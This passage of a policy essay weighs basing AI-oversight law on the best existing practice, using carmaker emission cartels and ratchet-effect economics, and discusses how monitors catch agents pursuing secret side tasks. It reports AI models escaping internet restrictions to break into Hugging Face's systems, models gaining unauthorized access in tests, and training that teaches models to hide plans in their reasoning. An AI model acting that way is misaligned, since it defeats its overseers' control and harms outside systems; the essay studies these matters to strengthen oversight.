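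Monitoring is further from being ready. None of the entries in the table gives the share of harmful actions that a monitor catches, so a regulator could not use any of the four rules to compute a minimum catch rate. It could require developers to run a monitor, but it would have to collect test results before it could set a standard for how well the monitor must work.

### Promises and practice

Most of the public evidence concerns what companies have promised, and their record of keeping those promises is uneven. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting their models against theft. A standard based on promises would have treated both commitments as equally good evidence of what companies do.

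The danger is greatest for the practices that outsiders can observe least. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts released models with those that companies use only internally. Customers and researchers can observe a released model and report problems, but internal use gives regulators no comparable signals.

A company's policy can also look better than its practices. In METR's comparison, xAI and the South Korean company Naver list loss of control among the dangers they address, while Anthropic lists weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. By that measure, xAI would seem ahead in the area that matters most for oversight of agents. But the experts who graded xAI for the Index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and no procedure linking breaches of its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model.

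Written policies can also understate what companies do. Stelling and colleagues scored only written commitments, so a company that did more than it promised would receive no credit for the extra measures. A regulator that relied on policies alone could set the minimum below what some companies already do.

Companies also change their written promises. METR found that eight companies had set conditions for halting development. According to the Future of Life Institute, four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally by mid-2026. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. A law based on that comparison would now require a promise that Anthropic, its leading author, has withdrawn.

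Drafters can reduce these problems by counting a practice only when someone outside the company has tested it. Very few practices would qualify at first, but they seem a safer basis for a legal duty than a long list of promises, and more would qualify as evaluators gained access.

### A monitor that worked on the last model

Unlike a plant's filter, which works about as well from year to year if someone maintains it, an AI monitor can become less effective even if no one changes it, because the developer replaces the model it watches. Stelling and colleagues warn that more capable systems might get around their restrictions or conceal dangerous abilities during tests. METR has built a prototype test of how well monitors catch agents that secretly pursue a side task, and how well agents can evade the monitors.

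This makes it easy to misjudge who leads. Suppose developer A's monitor catches 80 of 100 planted side tasks by its own very capable model, and developer B's catches 95 by a much weaker one. On these figures, B has the best oversight in the industry. An evaluator then swaps the monitors:

| | On A's stronger model | On B's weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| A's monitor | 80 | 98 |
| B's monitor | 50 | 95 |

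A's monitor is better on both models. If the law made A copy B's method, A would catch only 50 side tasks instead of 80. A law that set the minimum at B's 95 would require a result neither monitor has reached on a model as capable as A's.

A regulator could avoid the mistake by testing all monitors on the same recorded agent activity, but the companies would have to supply the records, which may contain trade secrets. Evaluators who work inside several companies could run the comparison with less risk of exposing those secrets. The records would also need to be replaced often, because newer agents may misbehave in ways that older records don't include.

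Setting a lower minimum for more capable models because they are harder to monitor would be a serious mistake, since the most dangerous models would then have the laxest standard. If A can catch only 80 side tasks where a weaker model's developer can catch 95, A should have to give its agents less freedom until it can catch more.

Developers usually start using a new model internally before they release it to customers. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its external tests relate to internal use, and it said that outsiders finished them only "after some period of broad internal use". A benchmark that applied only at release would not cover this period, so developers should have to retest their monitors before a new model starts work as an agent.

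### Combining the best parts

A regulator could identify the best version of each practice and require all of them together, although no company has adopted the whole set. To calculate what this would mean for written policies, Stelling and colleagues combined the highest scores that any company achieved on each criterion, which gave 54%. That is three times the median and 20 percentage points above Anthropic, the highest-scoring company.

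| Area | Best practices combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment of risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 39% | 17% |

The incinerator owners' objection to an imaginary "super unit" is weaker for governance, where the gap between the combined score and the median is widest. Anthropic describes an executive responsible for risk in some detail, while most of the other companies do not mention one. Appointing such an executive does not interfere with adopting another company's audit rules. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance scores can be higher because companies can borrow from older industries.

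Technical methods are more likely to conflict. One developer might get good results by reading its models' written reasoning, and another by punishing any reasoning during training that mentions breaking the rules. Using both methods could be worse than using the first alone, because the punishment can teach a model to write reasoning that hides its plans.

Even compatible methods draw on the same limited money and attention. If three companies each led on a different kind of monitoring, and each kind had an overhead like OpenAI's 20%, a rival required to use all three would have an overhead of about 60%, less whatever the systems could share. None of the three leaders would have shown that a company can operate with that much overhead.

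A sensible rule would let the regulator combine governance practices freely but require a trial before it combined technical ones. One developer could run the combined methods for a few months under an evaluator's supervision, perhaps at public expense. The trial would delay the standard, but much less than discovering after it took effect that two required methods interfere with each other.

### When the leaders fail

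During internal tests in July 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Claude models had also gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. Charnock and colleagues attribute the recent incidents to weaknesses in developers' internal monitoring and containment systems, which had not yet received meaningful independent scrutiny.

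OpenAI and Anthropic have the two highest scores in the Index, which uses evidence from up to about a month before the Hugging Face incident. If a law had required every developer to match them in June, it would have spread methods that were about to fail. Their failure is the most direct evidence so far that the best available oversight may be inadequate.

These failures had different causes, however, which complicates the evidence. The incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating arose where the company monitored very little, though it monitored some other work completely. A standard based on its most closely monitored work would have required much wider monitoring, which might have caught some of the incidents early. Where reviewers dismissed correct warnings, a rival with better-trained reviewers could have provided a useful benchmark.

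Anthropic's audit before release missed the problem. A law requiring every developer to perform that audit would have given more companies the same false reassurance.

The 2026 record shows that leading developers' oversight was not good enough, but it is no evidence that companies with no reported incidents oversaw their agents better. Leading developers probably run more capable agents, notice more of what goes wrong and disclose more of it.

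Expert assessments reach similar conclusions. *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) reports that the December 2025 edition of the Index found companies' practices "far short of emerging global standards". The institute's announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), described structural weaknesses even as the top companies widened their lead. The July edition's experts called the industry's attempts to prepare for existential dangers "entirely inadequate". One objected to relying on methods that inspect a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention".

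A sceptic may discount these judgements because the institute campaigns on AI risk, and one of its indicators records whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably refuse to endorse that call and still have excellent monitors. However, the experts saw what each company had disclosed, and they had little reason to flatter or punish anyone in public because the institute kept their individual grades confidential.

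The policy scores are a separate check. A company that adopted every leading practice would meet only 54% of the criteria that Stelling and colleagues drew from older high-risk industries. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their measures against loss of control were very underdeveloped. The 54% figure does not measure how safe the best combined package would be, because criteria can differ in how much they improve safety as well as in how hard they are to meet. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but that does not make the gap less dangerous.

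An AI regulator could not yet copy EPA's separate review of the remaining risk, because it could not quantify that risk. But before a new model starts work as an agent, the regulator could at least check whether any monitor has passed an independent test on a model that capable. If none has, the law could bar the developer's agents from reaching outside systems until one does. Evaluators would have to test that barrier too, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were already working under limits on their internet access.

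## Why a leader might hide or share a better method

A regulator that bases a standard on the best existing practice has to find out what that practice is, and a leading developer may prefer to hide it. If a developer discovers a cheaper way to monitor its agents, it can keep the savings for as long as nobody else knows. Once the regulator finds out, it can raise the standard, and the developer may lose those savings. But the developer could also profit from telling the regulator, because a higher standard may cost its rivals more than it costs the developer.

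Competition authorities in the United States and Europe have both accused carmakers of jointly holding back cleaner technology, though the European authorities established much more than the American ones.

### American carmakers and smog devices

In the early 1950s it became clear that cars caused much of the smog in American cities. On July 1, 1955, the main US carmakers signed a cross-licensing agreement for pollution-control devices, under which they exchanged technical data through their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. According to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Real, 1973), a ruling by a federal judge in California, they also agreed not to publish development data or offer a finished device to the public unless all of them consented. Any one carmaker could therefore stop another from announcing a better device.

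In January 1969, the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. The government charged them with conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution-control equipment, and in buying patents for it from outsiders (*United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, US District Court for the Central District of California, 1970).

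Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* described the main examples. General Motors had developed a part, costing the buyer $5 to $10, that fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine. All cars had it from the 1963 models. The government claimed the companies could have installed it a year earlier but had agreed to wait. It also claimed executives had lied when they called it "technologically impossible" to fit new exhaust controls to all 1966 models. The companies did fit them, supposedly only because outside firms had developed similar devices.

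The second allegation is more relevant to a best-available standard, because it concerns whether an industry misled the authorities about what it could do. But no court decided whether it was true. A grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone, and the carmakers denied any wrongdoing. After eight months of negotiation, the two sides settled without a trial in October 1969 through a consent decree, a court order that the parties agree on. Several states and cities wanted the decree to include an admission of liability, which would have helped them claim damages. The companies refused to settle on those terms, and the court approved the decree without an admission.

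Later lawsuits did not settle the facts either. States, cities and individuals asked Judge Real to make the carmakers install pollution controls on older cars at their own expense. He assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had made some agreement to delay devices that were "known and/or readily producible", but the plaintiffs had conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue. He dismissed 34 suits in 1973 because antitrust law protects competition, and he considered smog a nuisance that other laws had to address. An appeals court also dismissed the litigation in 1976, when it included suits by 22 states, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976).

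The terms of the 1955 agreement are well documented, but its effect on any particular device is not. Real called the companies' joint efforts "less than spectacular" and wrote that some companies had often used the agreement for selfish aims.

The sanction was mild, since the government had asked only for an order against such conduct in future, not for damages. The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982).

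The US District Court for the Central District of California loosened these terms in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which allowed lawful joint research but still prohibited agreements to delay devices. The carmakers had to send the Justice Department a copy of any new agreement with another manufacturer that restricted publicity about their research. They also had to license the older patents covered by the 1955 agreement, royalty-free, to anyone who asked. The judgment expired after five years.

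### European carmakers and AdBlue tanks

The European case concerned a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue. Using more of the solution can clean the exhaust better in some driving conditions, but then the car needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

On 25 June 2009 Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed to use small tanks that would last 10,000 kilometres. For most manufacturers this meant 8 to 10 litres, so the companies were assuming that a car would use 0.8 to 1 litre per 1,000 kilometres. A car that used 2 litres per 1,000 kilometres to clean its exhaust better would have emptied a 10-litre tank after 5,000 kilometres.

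According to the European Commission's official summary in Polish, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the companies also signalled to each other that they would not try to do better than the law required. They exchanged information about tank sizes, ranges and expected AdBlue use until 1 October 2014, when they confirmed that they could not agree on a uniform tank. They never introduced one, and their tanks remained much larger than those they had discussed.

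Unlike the American companies, all three groups acknowledged their involvement, according to EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning*. But the Commission treated the agreement as an infringement "by object", meaning conduct that by its nature can restrict competition. It therefore did not have to prove that the agreement made any car dirtier.

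BMW denies that its talks with other carmakers influenced its products. Its spokesman, Rebstock, writes in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that most of its cars had two AdBlue tanks and that the Commission dropped its claim that the companies had jointly developed software to restrict AdBlue dosing. According to the law firm Ashurst, the Commission also dropped a claim about particle filters for petrol cars because it considered the evidence insufficient. BMW is defending itself, but the Commission's own finding about the larger tanks supports its denial.

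The fines came to €875 million, of which the Volkswagen group owed €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. This was the first EU cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development, as DieselNet notes, so the Commission reduced all the fines by 20%.

Neither case proves that companies hid a better method to avoid a stricter rule later. The European companies had more ordinary reasons to prefer small tanks, which made cars lighter and left more room for other parts. Both cases also concerned agreements between competitors. A developer that alone decides to keep a better monitor secret has made no such agreement, so the rules that the authorities used against the carmakers would not apply.

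### The ratchet effect

Even without any agreement, a company has a reason to hold back if doing well now will raise its own target later. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In 1980 the economist Martin Weitzman modelled it with a factory that receives a bonus for every unit it produces above its target. The planner raises the next target by some fraction of the excess.

Producing one more unit earns the factory a bonus of *b* now. But next year's target goes up by a fraction *λ* of that unit, so the factory loses *λb* of next year's bonus. If its output then returns to normal, the increase in the target gradually fades. Adding up these losses, with later years discounted at an interest rate *r*, leaves an effective reward of

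*b* × *r* / (*r* + *λ*)

If the interest rate is 10% and a planner adds half of any output above the target to the next target, the factory in effect keeps a sixth of its bonus. The factory will work less hard every year, even though the planner never reduced the official bonus.

In this model, the target falls again if output falls. A legal standard that can never fall is harsher on a company that has one unusually good year. If one extra unit permanently raises the target by half a unit, and nothing else would have raised it, the factory loses half a bonus every later year. At 10% interest, those losses are equivalent to losing five bonuses today, while the extra unit earned only one. A standard that can never fall therefore protects the public when leaders get worse, but also gives leaders a stronger reason to hide what they can do.

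Weitzman took the planner's rule as given. Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole asked in 1985 what happens if the planner sets new terms in each period, using what it has learned. An efficient firm then has a reason to imitate an inefficient one, because revealing its efficiency would bring tougher terms. The planner would like to promise not to use the information, but the firm knows the planner will be tempted to break that promise. To learn the truth, the planner may have to offer generous terms at the start, which sometimes cost more than the information is worth.

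In 1988, Dennis Yao applied similar reasoning to US car emissions. The regulator wants to force the industry to develop better technology, but the industry knows more than the regulator about what research could achieve. It can therefore do less research and end up with a weaker standard. This form of the problem is more troublesome because there is no hidden method for an inspector to find.

In 2006 Steven Puller examined an industry with several competing firms. A firm may want to innovate so that the regulator will set a stricter standard, if its rivals would find that standard more expensive to meet. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. It works against the ratchet effect, but only if the firms compete. If all the firms in an industry agree to hold back, as the US government alleged in 1969, none of them can gain this way.

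### The price of disclosure over five years

Suppose an AI developer spends $100 million a year on the computing it monitors and another $20 million on the monitoring, the same proportion OpenAI has reported. It then finds a monitor that does the same job for $10 million. If it reports the new method, the regulator raises the standard after year two, and the developer has to spend the savings on catching more attacks.

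| Year | Saving if hidden ($ million) | Saving if disclosed ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 20 |

Disclosure costs the developer $30 million, or about $23 million if it discounts later years at 10%. The developer will disclose only if it expects to gain more than that in other ways.

The developer may gain if disclosure raises its rivals' costs. Suppose the higher standard costs each of two rivals $15 million a year in years three to five, or $90 million in total. They may have to raise their prices or delay a new model. If this increases the developer's profits by a fifth of its rivals' added costs, it gains $18 million. Without discounting, it would still lose $12 million by disclosing, so a better reputation among customers, regulators and potential employees would have to be worth at least that much.

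Secrecy is also less valuable if someone else is likely to find the method. If a rival discovers and reports it a year later, and the standard rises after year three, the first developer has gained only $10 million by hiding it, and the rival gets the credit. A method that many researchers are close to finding is therefore less likely to stay hidden than one that depends on a company's unusual data or systems.

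A developer has less reason to hide a method that improves results without saving money, since it has no savings to lose. But if the standard can never fall, a developer that reports the improvement can't later abandon the method, for example if it slows down a new model.

### How far one company moves the standard

The ratchet effect also depends on how the law calculates the standard. Suppose five developers catch 80, 75, 70, 60 and 50 out of 100 simulated attacks, and the leader then improves by 10 points:

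| Rule | Standard before | Standard after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the single best | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Match the average of the best five | 67 | 69 | 2 |

Under the single-best rule, the law requires the leader to keep matching its own new result. Even a drop from 90 to 89 would be a violation unless the law allowed for variability. Under the average rule, the leader could fall from 90 to 69 and still comply, so it has much less reason to hide its improvement.

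But using the average also weakens the incentive to disclose. If the leader discloses its better method, the developer that catches 50 attacks has to gain 40 points instead of 30 under the single-best rule, but only 19 instead of 17 under the average. A leader that hopes to raise its rivals' costs would therefore benefit far more from disclosing under the single-best rule.

A single-best rule makes an agreement to hold back improvements harder to maintain, because any company that breaks it can raise everyone's standard by the full amount of its improvement. Under a best-five average, the others could tolerate one company breaking the agreement because the standard would hardly move. The average is probably still safer where companies act independently and care more about their own costs than their rivals'. An average of the best two would fall between these rules: a 10-point improvement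 by the leader would raise the standard by 5 points.

### What AI developers publish and withhold

AI developers already publish a good deal about oversight. OpenAI has published its monitoring costs, and Anthropic has published an unflattering experiment with flawed training environments. Anthropic has also released its testing tool, Petri, for anyone to use. In 2025 the two companies tested each other's models and published the results.

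Leading developers also share some information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. But the agreement mainly covers dangers, so a member could cooperate fully and still keep a better monitor to itself.

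Other evidence suggests that a leader might hide a better method. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun waiting six months before publishing strategically important research on generative AI, partly to protect its competitive position. This shows that a leading laboratory will hold back research for commercial reasons, though the policy was not specifically about oversight. Anthropic also redacted parts of its risk report, and four companies did not answer the AI Safety Index survey.

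Developers also have good security reasons to keep details private. If a company publishes exactly what its monitor looks for, criminals can design attacks that avoid it. The description may also end up in later models' training data, and those models could learn from it how to evade the monitor. Unlike a cleaner exhaust system, an oversight method can therefore become less effective when its owner explains how it works.

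But these reasons apply mostly to how a method works and much less to how well it works. A developer can say that its monitor catches 95 of 100 simulated attacks without describing the monitor. If the developer won't share such results even with a regulator in confidence, security is a less convincing explanation for its secrecy.

None of this evidence includes a case in which an AI developer hid an oversight method to avoid a stricter rule. That is only weak reassurance, because successful concealment would leave few traces. Developers have been fairly open, but until recently they had little reason to hide anything from lawmakers, since openness could hardly increase their legal duties. They might publish less under a law that used their results to set a minimum standard.

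### Finding methods that companies do not volunteer

The most direct remedy is to make reporting compulsory. Each developer would regularly send the regulator its monitoring costs and test results, along with any method that had materially improved either. The regulator would keep this information confidential, much as the EU tries to protect plant data in its permit reviews.

This would require penalties large enough to make hiding a method unprofitable. If a regulator discovers half of all hidden methods, a developer that gains $30 million from hiding one should face a fine of more than $60 million. The $1 million maximum for a first violation in New York's frontier AI law would be far too small, even if the regulator caught every case.

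Compulsory reporting is a poor solution to Yao's version of the problem, because a company can avoid reporting a good method by not looking for one, or by never running the test that would show how good it is. The law should therefore require developers to run a common set of tests, whatever they expect to find. Even then, a reporting rule can't easily stop a company from choosing not to fund research into better monitors.

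Evaluators embedded in a company could check these reports. They might notice that a developer's monitoring costs had halved, or that one team used a better monitor than the rest of the company. A visit of a few weeks is too short for this, so it would probably require the longer arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised.

An evaluator that works inside several developers could carry secrets from one to another, even by accident. The safest arrangement would let evaluators tell the regulator, but not other developers, what they had seen. Their contracts should also let them report a better method without the company's permission. Otherwise a leader could admit evaluators for the sake of its reputation and still control what the regulator learned from them.

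The European car case shows the value of rewarding informants. Daimler reported the cartel in December 2015 and avoided a fine of about €727 million, according to Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission* (2021). Volkswagen applied for leniency seven months later and had its fine cut by 45%. Each member therefore had a strong reason to report the cartel first. But the reward did not work quickly, since Daimler came forward more than a year after the conduct had ended.

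A leniency programme of this kind works only against agreements between developers. A developer that hides a method alone has no partner that might report it, so the regulator would have to rely on employees. The engineers who build a monitor know how well it works, and some will later move to other companies.

California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. An employee who reported that the company had a better monitor it wasn't using might not be protected, since leaving it unused is not obviously a violation and may not create a specific danger. Requiring developers to report improvements would solve much of this problem, because hiding one would then break the law. Employees would still need a way to show the regulator technical evidence without breaking a confidentiality agreement.

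### Making disclosure less costly

A legislature could also reduce a leader's losses from disclosure by waiting longer to raise the standard. In the five-year example, the standard rises after year two. If it rose after year four instead, the developer would keep its savings for two more years, and disclosure would cost it $10 million instead of $30 million. US air-toxics law does something similar, except in small industries, by disregarding some plants that have only just taken the lead.

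The drawback is that every other company also gets two more years to use worse monitors. The regulator could instead raise the standard for the others after year two and give the company that disclosed its method until the end of year four. That company's cost would still be $10 million, and its rivals' added costs would give it another reason to disclose. But it might run its better monitor at less than full strength while its competitors had to meet the new standard.

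A grace period would be hard to justify for dangerous agents. It seems more suitable for routine internal work, where a small loss of monitoring does little harm. It could also be much shorter than two years. At the pace of development in summer 2026, a few months might cover most of the time in which a new method gives its owner an advantage.

Credit for disclosure would let the standard rise without delay. Rivals could pay the company whose method they use. If two rivals each paid $5 million a year in years three to five, the leader would recover the whole $30 million. The regulator might have to set the fee, since a leader free to charge any price might make the standard too expensive for others to meet.

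The free licences in the American car judgment helped spread older devices, but requiring all leaders to give away every new method would weaken the reward for inventing one. Free licences make more sense as a sanction for companies that have suppressed a method.

The government could also pay companies to disclose better methods, or name the inventor in a public register like the one proposed for the EU's state-of-the-art measures. Public credit costs little and may be enough to persuade a company that already gains from its reputation for safety. It would be a weaker incentive for a company whose customers don't care how it monitors its own agents. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole's work suggests that a regulator may have to be more generous at first than it would like.

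Whatever form the credit takes, the regulator should give it only after an independent test. Without one, developers could split one improvement into many small disclosures, or report a method that works only on their own systems. Giving more credit for results that outsiders can reproduce would also encourage developers to explain their methods well enough for others to use.

### What competitors may do together

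Developers may hesitate to work together on oversight if they fear an antitrust case. Chrysler argued in 1969 that the government's antitrust charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint efforts against pollution. The concern is reasonable, because a single company may lack the data or staff to solve a difficult safety problem.

On the day of the decision, the European Commission's competition department sent a letter explaining which of the carmakers' joint work it saw no reason to investigate further (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021). The companies had developed a common software platform for AdBlue dosing, which each applied to its cars using its own data. They had also jointly written minimum quality requirements for parts, though each remained free to demand more.

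By the same reasoning, AI developers could probably build a monitoring platform together if each decided for itself how to use it. They could also agree on a minimum test for monitors, provided that anyone could run a harder one. They would be acting much more like the carmakers if they agreed that no company would monitor more than half of its agents' actions, or that none would announce a better monitor until the others consented.

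Exchanging information is riskier when it reveals what each company plans to do. The carmakers' talks about AdBlue supply were acceptable insofar as the companies shared the data needed to estimate demand only in anonymised and aggregated form. Developers can warn each other about a new kind of attack without revealing how much they intend to spend on monitoring next year. But with so few leading developers, averages do little to protect each company's secrets, so a body such as the Frontier Model Forum should leave comparisons of results and plans to a regulator.

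The letter gives AI developers only limited protection because it expresses the competition department's view, not a formal Commission decision, and concerns one set of facts. To encourage cooperation, a law could let developers submit a proposed project to the competition authority and receive an answer before they begin. The American judgment included a weaker version of this. The carmakers had to file certain agreements, but they could still face a lawsuit if the government did not respond.

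Companies may also want to agree on what to tell lawmakers. The Commission's competition department accepted a common position on future emissions legislation, as long as the carmakers did not use the discussions to coordinate their conduct in the market. The 1982 American judgment similarly allowed joint statements to regulators but prohibited agreements not to file individual ones. An AI law should include that prohibition and require each developer to answer separately when regulators ask what its monitors can achieve. If four companies then claimed that a 90% catch rate was impossible, regulators could check this against the fifth company's results.
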